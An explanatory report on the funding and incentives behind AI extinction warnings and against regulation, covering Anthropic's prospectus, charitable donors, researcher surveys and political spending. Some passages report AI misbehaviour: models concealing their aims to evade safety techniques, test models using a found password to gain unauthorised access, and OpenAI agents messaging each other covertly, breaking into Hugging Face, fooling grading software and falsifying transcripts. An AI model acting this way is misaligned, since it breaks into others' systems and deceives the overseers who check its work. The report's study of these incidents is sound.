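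Anthropic may have started with a modest bill because it thought a stricter one could not pass. But it had publicly warned that AI might cause a catastrophe while privately proposing weaker controls than other safety advocates wanted. Its bill would have limited the government's power over Anthropic, and nothing in the leaked terms suggests a plan to burden start-ups.

### The legal weight of a risk factor

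A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus, a legal document that lists its material risks, called risk factors. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding whether to buy.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contains a false statement of material fact or leaves out a fact needed to avoid misleading them. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Its directors and the banks selling the shares are also liable unless they show they investigated with reasonable care. If an investor paid $80 for a share in a new company, and the price fell to $50 when a problem the company had left out came to light, she could claim up to $30. If the company had sold a billion shares, total claims could reach $30 billion.

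A company can therefore face a ruinous investors' lawsuit if it omits a danger, but almost no liability for listing one that never materialises. In *AI*, a post on a securities law blog, Ervine (2026) says one purpose of risk factors is to protect against lawsuits. She had searched earlier filings for warnings that AI might destroy humanity and found only mild phrases about "ethical issues" and "broad effects on society", which the companies tied to their reputations.

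State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argued that a filed warning would be riskier for Anthropic than its earlier ones, because hostile lawyers, senators and investors betting against the shares could all quote it. That risk is real, but it comes mainly from people other than shareholders. Someone injured by an AI system could use the prospectus to show that the company had foreseen the danger. A shareholder who lost money would find it harder to complain, because the company had warned her. A risk disclosure is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than a warning that works against the company's interests, although executives are less free to exaggerate in a prospectus than in an interview.

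### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains its prospectus, became public on 26 October. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for the rocket and AI company SpaceX. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) put the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. But length alone is weak evidence that a section warns of catastrophe. The quantum computing company Quantinuum's section had 50,400 words, and much of Anthropic's covers ordinary business problems such as its dependence on a few large customers.

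Unusually, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged such concerns within its own organisation. Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their aims, and that its ability to measure whether they were pursuing the right goals "may decline as a result". Claude now writes much of the company's code and does some of its safety research, so a model with the wrong goals could damage the work meant to detect such goals.

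Some of these warnings describe past incidents. Four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One found a password, used it to gain administrator access, and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing any goal beyond completing their tasks.

Anthropic also wrote that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. AI insurers have no history comparable to the century of storm records that hurricane insurers can use to build catastrophe models.

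Public anger is listed as a separate risk. An accident involving any company's AI could bring a backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", and opposition to data centres could raise costs. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* noted that SpaceX's prospectus did not dwell on public hostility to AI, although SpaceX expected much of its future revenue to come from the technology. Anthropic's own warnings may add to this hostility. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company told investors its position on safety could attract "disproportionate regulatory action". This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that its warnings are simply good for business.

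### The cost of safeguards

Anthropic gave investors at least one example of caution slowing its work. It delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). A month is a long time in this industry, but the company also has a commercial reason to protect a model that costs many millions of dollars to train. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), which covered the filing plans in September, reported that Anthropic admitted the returns on its safety spending were unclear.

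Shareholders will have limited power to stop such spending. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh profit against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake generally chooses a majority of the board. But the company still needs money. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amended prospectus of 2 November listed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. That is more than 13 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter, when Anthropic took in almost $17 billion. It can meet these commitments only if it keeps growing quickly, which gives it a strong incentive not to slow down.

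### The prospectus and the public warnings

Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. In September 2026 he warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to direct a swarm of software agents that could take over the internet. Evan Hubinger had admitted that the company had no plan for controlling a superintelligence. The warnings in the prospectus are vaguer. Most describe what "could" or "may" happen, and they tend to end by describing harm to the company's business.

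State of AI predicted in September that lawyers would describe the risk of extinction as regulatory exposure, damaged reputation and legal liability. This was largely right, although Anthropic's IPO filing also named the risk to humanity outright. Mowshowitz (2026), a newsletter writer who has long warned of extinction, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentioned that risk only briefly and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company described the dangers to shareholders at length but said little about the dangers to everyone else. He would like AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public.

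By law, a prospectus is supposed to be about investors' money, which explains some of this difference. The difference also counts against the theory that Anthropic uses warnings of extinction mainly to impress investors. If it did, the prospectus would probably contain the boldest version of the warning, unless Anthropic's lawyers had prevented it.

The more troubling difference concerns AI that improves itself. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that its main plan was to have its models build better models, and that it would lose to rivals if it failed. In the amended prospectus, the company added that it might "imminently" reach the point its safety policy calls "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". It had warned the public about the same process in June. The two messages are compatible, but the prospectus presented self-improving AI to investors as both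 a danger and a business plan.

In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had filed a confidential draft of its prospectus (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). American law requires a company to publish such a draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. Until then, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI tells investors the same thing about the danger from AI as it tells everyone else.

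### Two filings and two calls for a slowdown

Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slowdown and moved towards selling shares in the same two weeks of June 2026. Anthropic announced its confidential draft filing on 1 June. Three days later its research institute published "When AI builds itself", which recommended that the world keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the development of the most capable AI. OpenAI's filing followed on 8 June. Both companies also released new flagship models and offered free developer tools during those two weeks (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*).

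Anthropic's report contained good news for investors as well as a warning. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic disclosed in the report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's software, and that a typical engineer produced about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. These figures support the warning because they are evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but they also advertise Claude.

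*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cautions against dismissing the timing of Anthropic's report as hypocrisy. The company knew about its own filing when it published the report, and could have waited if it had wanted to reassure investors. But its proposal committed it to very little. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), Anthropic wanted a slowdown only if its competitors around the world agreed and someone could enforce it. Supporting a pause on those terms requires nothing of Anthropic until the others accept. A company that sincerely feared losing a race to less careful rivals would set the same condition, so the condition is not evidence of whether Anthropic meant it.

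Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that Altman published a long post alongside OpenAI's IPO announcement, arguing that a handful of companies or governments should not control AI. Strict limits on who may build advanced models could produce that kind of control, so his argument is in tension with his 2023 request for licences.

### Rival yardsticks for limiting AI

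On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The Next Web reported the proposal in "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get".

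They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Testers give the model a passage and record the probability it assigned to each actual next word. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If the probabilities were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean would be 1/4 and the perplexity would be 4, meaning the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

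Perplexity takes little compute to measure and gives a single number, so it is attractive for an agreement between competitors. But it mainly reflects the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. This can make the model much better at programming, for example, without improving its perplexity.

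Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier". He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

A limit on perplexity would first stop whichever company was best at predicting text. Competitors could then catch up, and a company that was especially good at reinforcement learning could keep improving its products. Any company that refused to sign would gain even more. OpenAI chose the measure knowing how its own models scored, so outsiders would need to compare those scores with its rivals' to judge whether the choice favours OpenAI.

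Kaplan's objections point towards a broader measure of what models can do. This would close the gap for reinforcement learning, but someone would have to choose and weight the tasks, and companies that helped could favour their own strengths. A broad standard can also leave much room for judgement. Under its existing safety policy, for example, Anthropic uses its own internal estimates to decide whether AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress.

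How high the limit is set may matter more to both companies than how it is measured. A high limit would cost them nothing for years, and governments might conclude from it that stricter laws were unnecessary. A limit low enough to stop the next model would be expensive, especially for Anthropic, which would still owe hundreds of billions of dollars for computers.

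## Philanthropic money behind AI extinction warnings

Many of the organisations that warn of human extinction from AI depend on donations and have no shares to sell or AI models to promote. Most of the donations come from a few people who made fortunes in technology. Some of these donors own, or used to own, parts of the companies that the organisations warn about.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, which called itself Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety organisations, the nonprofits that study or campaign on severe harm from advanced AI. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Tuna said in a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that other donors contributed over $200 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports more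 than $1 billion for all causes, including global health and farm animal welfare, so other donors supplied up to a fifth of the total. Coefficient Giving's founders sympathised with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in building stronger AI models, owes most of its wealth to one gift. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a creator of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave it cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million. Jaan Tallinn, who helped to develop Skype, co-founded the institute and does much of his own giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. His grants are usually far smaller than Buterin's gift, such as $586,000 for Palisade Research, which studies how AI systems might escape human control. Sam Bankman-Fried, who is serving a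 25-year sentence for fraud, was another large donor until his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022.

Organisations in this field often share donors. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, secured more than $30 million in 2025. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), names as donors Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences, the charity of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the May 2023 statement on extinction, received more than $10 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023.

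The fear that AI could wipe out humanity predates most of the philanthropic money behind such warnings. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace it to what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to speed up the arrival of machines more capable than people. By 2005 its staff had concluded that such machines could wipe out humanity, and they began working to prevent it. They had only a small group of private donors at the time, and the change meant giving up the institute's original purpose. Siméon Campos is an insider who founded SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety.

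### Two totals

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, has spent years mapping these donors. Fortune (2025) reported her estimate that they had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing extinction risk. The Trump adviser David Sacks cited her work as evidence that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured. In October 2026 she raised her estimate to $2.879 billion, of which Coefficient Giving accounted for $2.034 billion, or about 71%.

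The new total combines past grants, transfers and commitments projected for the rest of 2026. Including transfers risks counting the same money twice. If a donor gives a fund $100 million and the fund passes $60 million of it to a research group, adding both figures gives $160 million, although only $100 million has entered the field.

According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the funder committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. For the years up to 2024, Longterm Wiki repeats a count from the online forum LessWrong of about $336 million, or 12% of everything the funder had given. Adding that count to the 2025 figure and the $1 billion expected for 2026 gives a rough total of $1.7 billion, some $350 million less than Weiss-Blatt's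 figure.

Different definitions could explain much of the gap. The LessWrong count looks too narrow, since Coefficient Giving's figure for 2024 alone is half of it. The funder's own figures cover technical research, security and bringing new people into the field, and may leave out the policy work it also supports, so Weiss-Blatt's number for Coefficient Giving is plausible. But about half of that number is for a single year, and some of that year's figure was still a forecast. Commitments can also take years to spend. One 2026 grant, for example, gives Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, $68 million over three years.

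Neither figure shows how much of the money paid for warnings. Coefficient Giving mentions $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will do alignment research, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users. It also gave $10 million to start an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. With the Epoch AI grant, these grants total about $308 million, and none is mainly for publicity. The research they fund may well be used in warnings, as Exxon's climate research was, but Sacks's argument depends on the total spent on persuasion, which nobody has published.

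*The $43 Billion Machine*, by the conservative campaign group Bull Moose Project, gives a much larger sum, describing a network of donors that has already spent $5.9 billion and promised another $37.8 billion. The $5.9 billion includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving for all the causes it supports. In July 2026, for example, Coefficient Giving promised $1 billion to GiveWell, which looks for cheap ways to save lives in poor countries. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) is about health and poverty, not AI. Coefficient Giving's AI grants up to the end of 2025 came to roughly $690 million by the narrow count, less than a fifth of the $3.9 billion.

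The list of donors is also odd because it includes Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who has started an AI company and argues that AI will give people more power over their lives. He seems to be on the list because he gives heavily to Democrats.

Buzzetti, in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, says the network spent the whole $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes", but the report's summary puts political giving at $611 million, about a tenth as much. The summary also shows that the group's figures don't measure spending on AI warnings. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post about the report, points out that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, to which Trump gave $1 million.

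| Figure | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351 million | AI safety research, security and recruitment |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | The same kinds of work, partly a forecast |
| Weiss-Blatt, October 2026 | $2.879 billion | Several donors' past grants, transfers and projected commitments |
| Bull Moose Project, already spent | $5.9 billion | Grants for many causes, and political giving |
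| Bull Moose Project, promised | $37.8 billion | Future gifts, mostly from Anthropic's founders, to causes they have yet to choose |

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the price the company sold its shares for in November, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The pledges are not legally binding, and they do not require the founders to fund AI safety or left-wing causes. The day after the shares began trading, Trump's Treasury secretary said that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, the government's savings scheme for children.

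### Donors with shares in AI companies

People who fear AI have invested in it from the beginning. Campos and Schiff write that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, then the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. Tallinn also invested in DeepMind, and in May 2021 he led Anthropic's first large investment round, which raised $124 million. In 2023 he told Semafor that he had hoped to push AI companies towards safety from the inside, but that he thought the approach had failed.

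For example, SaferAI's main funder is Tallinn, and an Anthropic researcher advises it on projects that include its method for rating companies. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* says SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy, and compares the arrangement to an early investor in a drug company paying for the institute that evaluates the drug. It also acknowledges three downgrades, which suggest that SaferAI does not simply give its funder's company good marks. The conflict of interest remains, but SaferAI could address much of it by disclosing it in a few sentences beside each rating.

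Open Philanthropy was once much more forthcoming about a similar link. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, and its chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, joined the company's board. The public page about the grant disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, one of them Dario Amodei, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky joined the staff of Anthropic, the Amodeis' later company, in 2025.

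Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic. Pollard reports that a spokesperson told the New York Times that he and Tuna had moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. This answers the suspicion that Moskovitz funds warnings to get richer. But the couple have not named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't see what it will do with the shares. If the shares fund grants, the money available to grantees will still rise and fall with Anthropic's value.

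The same is true of most of the new money the field is expecting. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in charitable assets. Spending a tenth of that each year would mean roughly $37 billion annually for all causes. A model on a forecasting website, *AI safety philanthropic capital*, estimates what might go to AI safety in the narrow sense. In its middle scenario, Anthropic's founders supply about $3.7 billion a year and the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, supplies $3.2 billion. Each extra percentage point of Anthropic that the founders own would add $326 million a year, about one and a half times what the model counts as the whole field's funding in 2025. (That implies a 2025 total of only about $220 million, less than Coefficient Giving says it committed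 by itself, so the definitions vary here too.)

Anthropic has tied its corporate giving even more closely to its value. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company promises 5% of its shares to a new fund, and its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the baseline were $1 trillion, the fund would start with $50 billion. If the company then grew to $1.5 trillion, the fund could hold 7%, or $105 billion, so a 50% rise in the company's value could more than double the value of the fund. Anthropic says that none of these shares will pay for lobbying or political gifts.

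Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming dependent on the price of AI companies. This dependence does not clearly encourage warnings of catastrophe. A foundation that held $10 billion in AI shares and gave away a tenth of its assets each year would give $1 billion a year. If one of its grantees won a ban that halved the value of the shares, its annual giving would fall to $500 million. A donor in that position has a financial reason to prefer research on making AI models safer to campaigns against building them, and mild criticism of its own company to harsh criticism. Tallinn's support for calls to stop or slow the most advanced AI goes against his interest as an investor, so a financial motive is harder to attribute to him.

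### A grantee investigates OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be working separately on hacking exercises, but they had found a way to leave each other messages. OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done. According to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. Redwood was therefore helping to judge how badly OpenAI had lost control of its AI while depending on a donor worried about uncontrollable AI.

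Three people did the work over six days at OpenAI's offices. Two were from METR, including Ajeya Cotra, who used to work at Coefficient Giving, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their finding that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they were trying to learn how to fool the software that marked their work.

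The report discloses that the researchers took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, limited the report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and set the dates and questions the researchers could cover. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had restricted them to events between 7 and 13 July. The researchers give the permitted period as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded an earlier series of incidents during training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

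METR also admits that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its researchers worried a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. It says these concerns affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though the researchers stand by their conclusions. The need for access gave the whole team a reason to play down the incident, although Redwood's grant may have given its researcher a reason to exaggerate it.

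The findings don't look like threat inflation. OpenAI had disclosed the attack before the report appeared, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company had also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check the main facts. The reviewers included reassuring details that an alarmist might have left out. The agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, but only on a small scale. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents were trying to deceive the marking software, not people.

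Coefficient Giving later mentioned Greenblatt's part in the investigation when it announced the further $70 million or more for Redwood. Redwood thus gained from the attention to an alarming incident it had helped to document, though that does not make the incident less real. The stronger worry is that Coefficient Giving hopes for donations from people who own shares in Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, and that few other groups have the skills to read a thousand long records of AI behaviour in a fortnight. OpenAI accepted the researchers anyway, which suggests that it trusted them to be fair.

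### Fellows, reporters and video creators

Donors have also funded people who work in government and journalism. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon pays the salaries of technology specialists who work in congressional offices and government departments. Some of its fellows were working for two of the committees that deal with AI while Congress was discussing whether to require licenses for powerful models.

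Open Philanthropy publicly listed its grants to Horizon, and Horizon says its donors play no part in choosing or placing fellows. The pool of applicants could still be skewed, because people worried about catastrophe may be keener to apply. A voter who reads about a senator's bill is also unlikely to learn who paid the adviser who worked on it. Congress has few specialists of its own and relies on fellows from many sources. Two months after its first article, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were also helping to pay for AI fellows.

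The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, another grantee of Open Philanthropy, pays reporters to cover AI at news organisations for up to two years. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile account, lists placements at NBC News, Bloomberg, Time, The Guardian and others, and blames the fellowships for coverage that treats AI as a slow apocalypse. The figure in its headline is the cost of an article and doesn't measure accuracy. To support the accusation, someone would have to compare the fellows' articles with those of other reporters at the same publications. Tarbell names its donors on its website and says they have no control over what the fellows write. That helps readers who already know about Tarbell, but other readers of a fellow's article need the newsroom to tell them about the funding.

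Sponsored videos can be clearer about their funding, because American rules require creators to say when someone has paid them. In 2025 the popular science channel SciShow told viewers that the campaign group ControlAI had sponsored its video about losing control of AI. The Future of Life Institute publicly invites creators to apply for funding for videos about AI and its dangers. Viewers of sponsored videos learn the sponsor's name, but usually not who funds the sponsor.

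Some groups now automate persuasion. The fundraising page of AIGSI × AISGF, two linked nonprofits, promotes targeted advertising and a chatbot that argues that AI might kill everyone. The nonprofits also test which arguments work best on different kinds of people. The page reports that users' average answer was nearly halfway along a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". This is poor evidence of persuasion, because people who dislike the chatbot can leave before they answer, and the scale has no option for people the chatbot made less worried. A group that selects arguments by how well they persuade will also probably pass over some good ones for more frightening ones, even if everything the chatbot writes is accurate.

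### Two surveys of AI researchers

Campaigners often cite AI researchers' views to support their warnings. The best-known figure comes from AI Impacts, a Californian research project partly funded by effective altruist donors. In late 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals. About 15% of the people it contacted replied. The typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5%.

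People who quote that number often leave out the second half of the question. Someone who fears that machines will make all the important decisions, while people live on, could answer 5% without expecting anybody to die. The wording also changed the result. When AI Impacts asked how likely the same outcome was to happen because people could not control advanced AI, the median answer was 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different groups answered the two questions, and the figures are evidently rough impressions rather than careful calculations.

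In 2025, researchers at University College London published a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers around the world. They asked about the benefits and dangers of AI in general rather than the chance of extinction, and only about 3% of respondents named existential risk as their concern.

The two surveys measure different things, though critics of extinction warnings use the second result to dismiss the first. If 100 researchers all thought AI had a 5% chance of destroying humanity and a 90% chance of flooding the internet with false information, their median estimate for extinction would be 5%. But if asked what worries them, all 100 might name false information, and the survey would find that nobody was concerned about extinction. Equally, people who had never thought about extinction may give a probability when asked for one. The London survey is better evidence of what researchers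 have on their minds, and the Californian one is better evidence of whether they rule out a catastrophe when asked. Between 38% and 51% of the researchers in the Californian survey, depending on the question, put the chance at 10% or more.

In each survey, more than half of the respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, a finding that both sides tend to omit.

The funding of both surveys is a reason to read their questions closely. The donors behind AI Impacts had an interest in showing that experts took extinction seriously. The London team used public research money, and its members study how science affects society, a field whose researchers usually focus more on present harms. AI Impacts published its questions and tried to avoid attracting only worried people by offering payment and revealing little about the subject in advance. Most respondents earn their living from AI, so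 they had interests too. They answered in 2023 or 2024, before AI agents broke into another company without being told to.

### The funders' reply

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that its early grants for AI safety now looked "quite prescient". He said that Redwood and similar groups would not exist without charity, that governments move too slowly and struggle to keep technical staff, and that companies should not regulate themselves. Asked about the impression that his organisation was the "Anthropic Foundation", he said it definitely was not and pointed out that it shares many interests with the OpenAI Foundation. But Smith describes it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives, and Berger expects it to advise some of the new donors. His denial will be harder to sustain if Anthropic's staff come to supply much of the money.

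His claim about foresight is partly right. Ten years ago, Coefficient Giving's staff were worrying about AI systems that act against their makers' wishes, a subject that, as Berger says, most people then found weird. Such systems now exist. But an attack on another company's computers is much less serious than extinction, and a donor who was right about the first danger could still be wrong about the second.

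Donors' choice of people who already believe in the danger explains more of this field than bribery does. The order of events often shows that the belief came before the money. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, signed the extinction statement in May 2023. Two years later he started LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safer AI, with about $30 million from donors who included Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. The money can't have caused an opinion he had already published. But it has paid for a staff, which makes his opinion more influential than that of an equally eminent researcher who sees no danger and runs no institute.

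Coefficient Giving actively looks for people to start organisations that it thinks should exist, and encourages groups it already supports to ask for more money. It also decides quickly. A typical grant now needs the approval of one person besides the official who investigated it, and the $10 million for the mathematicians' institute took 12 days from the first conversation. This approach suits a funder that expects powerful AI within a few years, but it lets a handful of people who share that expectation decide which ideas grow. Campos and Schiff note that critics call the field a "near-monoculture", and that some of its predictions can't be tested until it is too late to learn from them.

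Grantees may be under less pressure to exaggerate than climate campaign groups, which compete for the same $50 donations. Coefficient Giving says it has more promising projects than people to work on them. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the introduction to a July 2026 debate between Berger and the political theorist Rob Reich, predicts that money will arrive faster than anyone can absorb it. A researcher in such demand has little need to exaggerate, but she may still hesitate to publish a paper arguing that the danger is small if the same donor funds her employer and most of the others she might move to.

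Thomas Dietterich remarked that optimists are funded too, and the sums on their side are much larger. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was many times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in the whole year. AI companies use their revenue to hire researchers, and people who expect the technology to go well are more likely to apply, so this money also selects for optimists. Donors have helped to spread a mistake if extinction is less likely than safety organisations believe, but if it is more likely, the companies' money has helped to hide the danger.

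## Industry money behind warnings against AI regulation

AI companies and their investors also pay for warnings against regulating AI. The usual warning is that new rules would slow American companies, let China take the lead, and leave Americans poorer and less safe. These funders could lose money if lawmakers restricted AI, just as the oil companies that commissioned forecasts of economic ruin could have lost money from limits on carbon. Groups that want stricter rules get much of their money from Anthropic and its staff, and both sides spent heavily on the November 2026 US elections.

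### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the largest of the industry groups, started in August 2025. It is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must report its donors. Its launch statement promised to support AI-friendly candidates in both parties and oppose policies that would let China gain superiority in AI (Fortune, 2025). The group wants light regulation and a single national framework that overrides state laws.

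Three households gave $75 million of the $80.8 million that the network raised. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White, lists $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Andreessen and Horowitz's venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, so all three households have an interest in that company's freedom to operate.

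Other sources give larger totals. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported the group's announcement that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, and *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) gives $125 million. But the lead committee had paid out about $52 million by early November and had just over $20 million left after the election. Those amounts fit the tracker's figure of $75.1 million for that committee much better than they fit the larger totals. The announced totals may include unpaid pledges or money for the group's nonprofit arm.

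That arm, Build American AI, runs advertisements about policy. It is a "social welfare" organisation, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Such a group may praise or attack a candidate by name. If it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", according to the news site NOTUS, it only has to report the total it raised to the tax authorities once a year. Build American AI announced a $10 million campaign for a uniform national AI policy, and voters who saw the advertisements had no official record of who had paid for them.

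Leading the Future may also have obscured where its money went. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Intercept, which found that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. The network did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

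### How the other side hides its donors

The main group on the safety side, Public First Action, is also a social welfare nonprofit. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported at the end of June that Anthropic had given $20 million of the $80 million. The other $60 million came from donors the group does not have to name. Anthropic disclosed its gift and later doubled it to $40 million.

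Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending its money on elections. But a nonprofit that receives $20 million for other work can put a different donor's $20 million into campaigns. Public First Action passed about $24 million to three affiliated super PACs. Citation Needed's *Public First* records that Anthropic's staff also gave these super PACs more than $3.1 million in their own names, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

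The money behind the industry's super PACs is easier to trace than the money on the safety side. Anyone can look up the Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman gifts. On the safety side, the super PAC that supports Democrats had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, about three-quarters of it directly from Public First Action. Its reports correctly name the nonprofit as the donor, but voters can learn little from them about who gave the nonprofit the money.

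### Innovation Council Action and Meta

Innovation Council Action, another nonprofit that can keep its donors secret, announced plans to spend $100 million on the elections. Its founder Taylor Budowich, an ally of President Trump, told Fox News that "America will win the AI race against China, period." Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* also quotes a promise to hold policymakers accountable if they don't stand with the president.

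There was little public evidence by June 2026 that the group had spent that money. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record of the group spending directly on federal elections or giving to federal committees. Its video praising American AI companies had 15 views. The group may have spent money on state elections, which each state records separately. Even so, counting the $100 million as industry spending would repeat the mistake of people who count every dollar pledged by Anthropic's founders as money for AI warnings.

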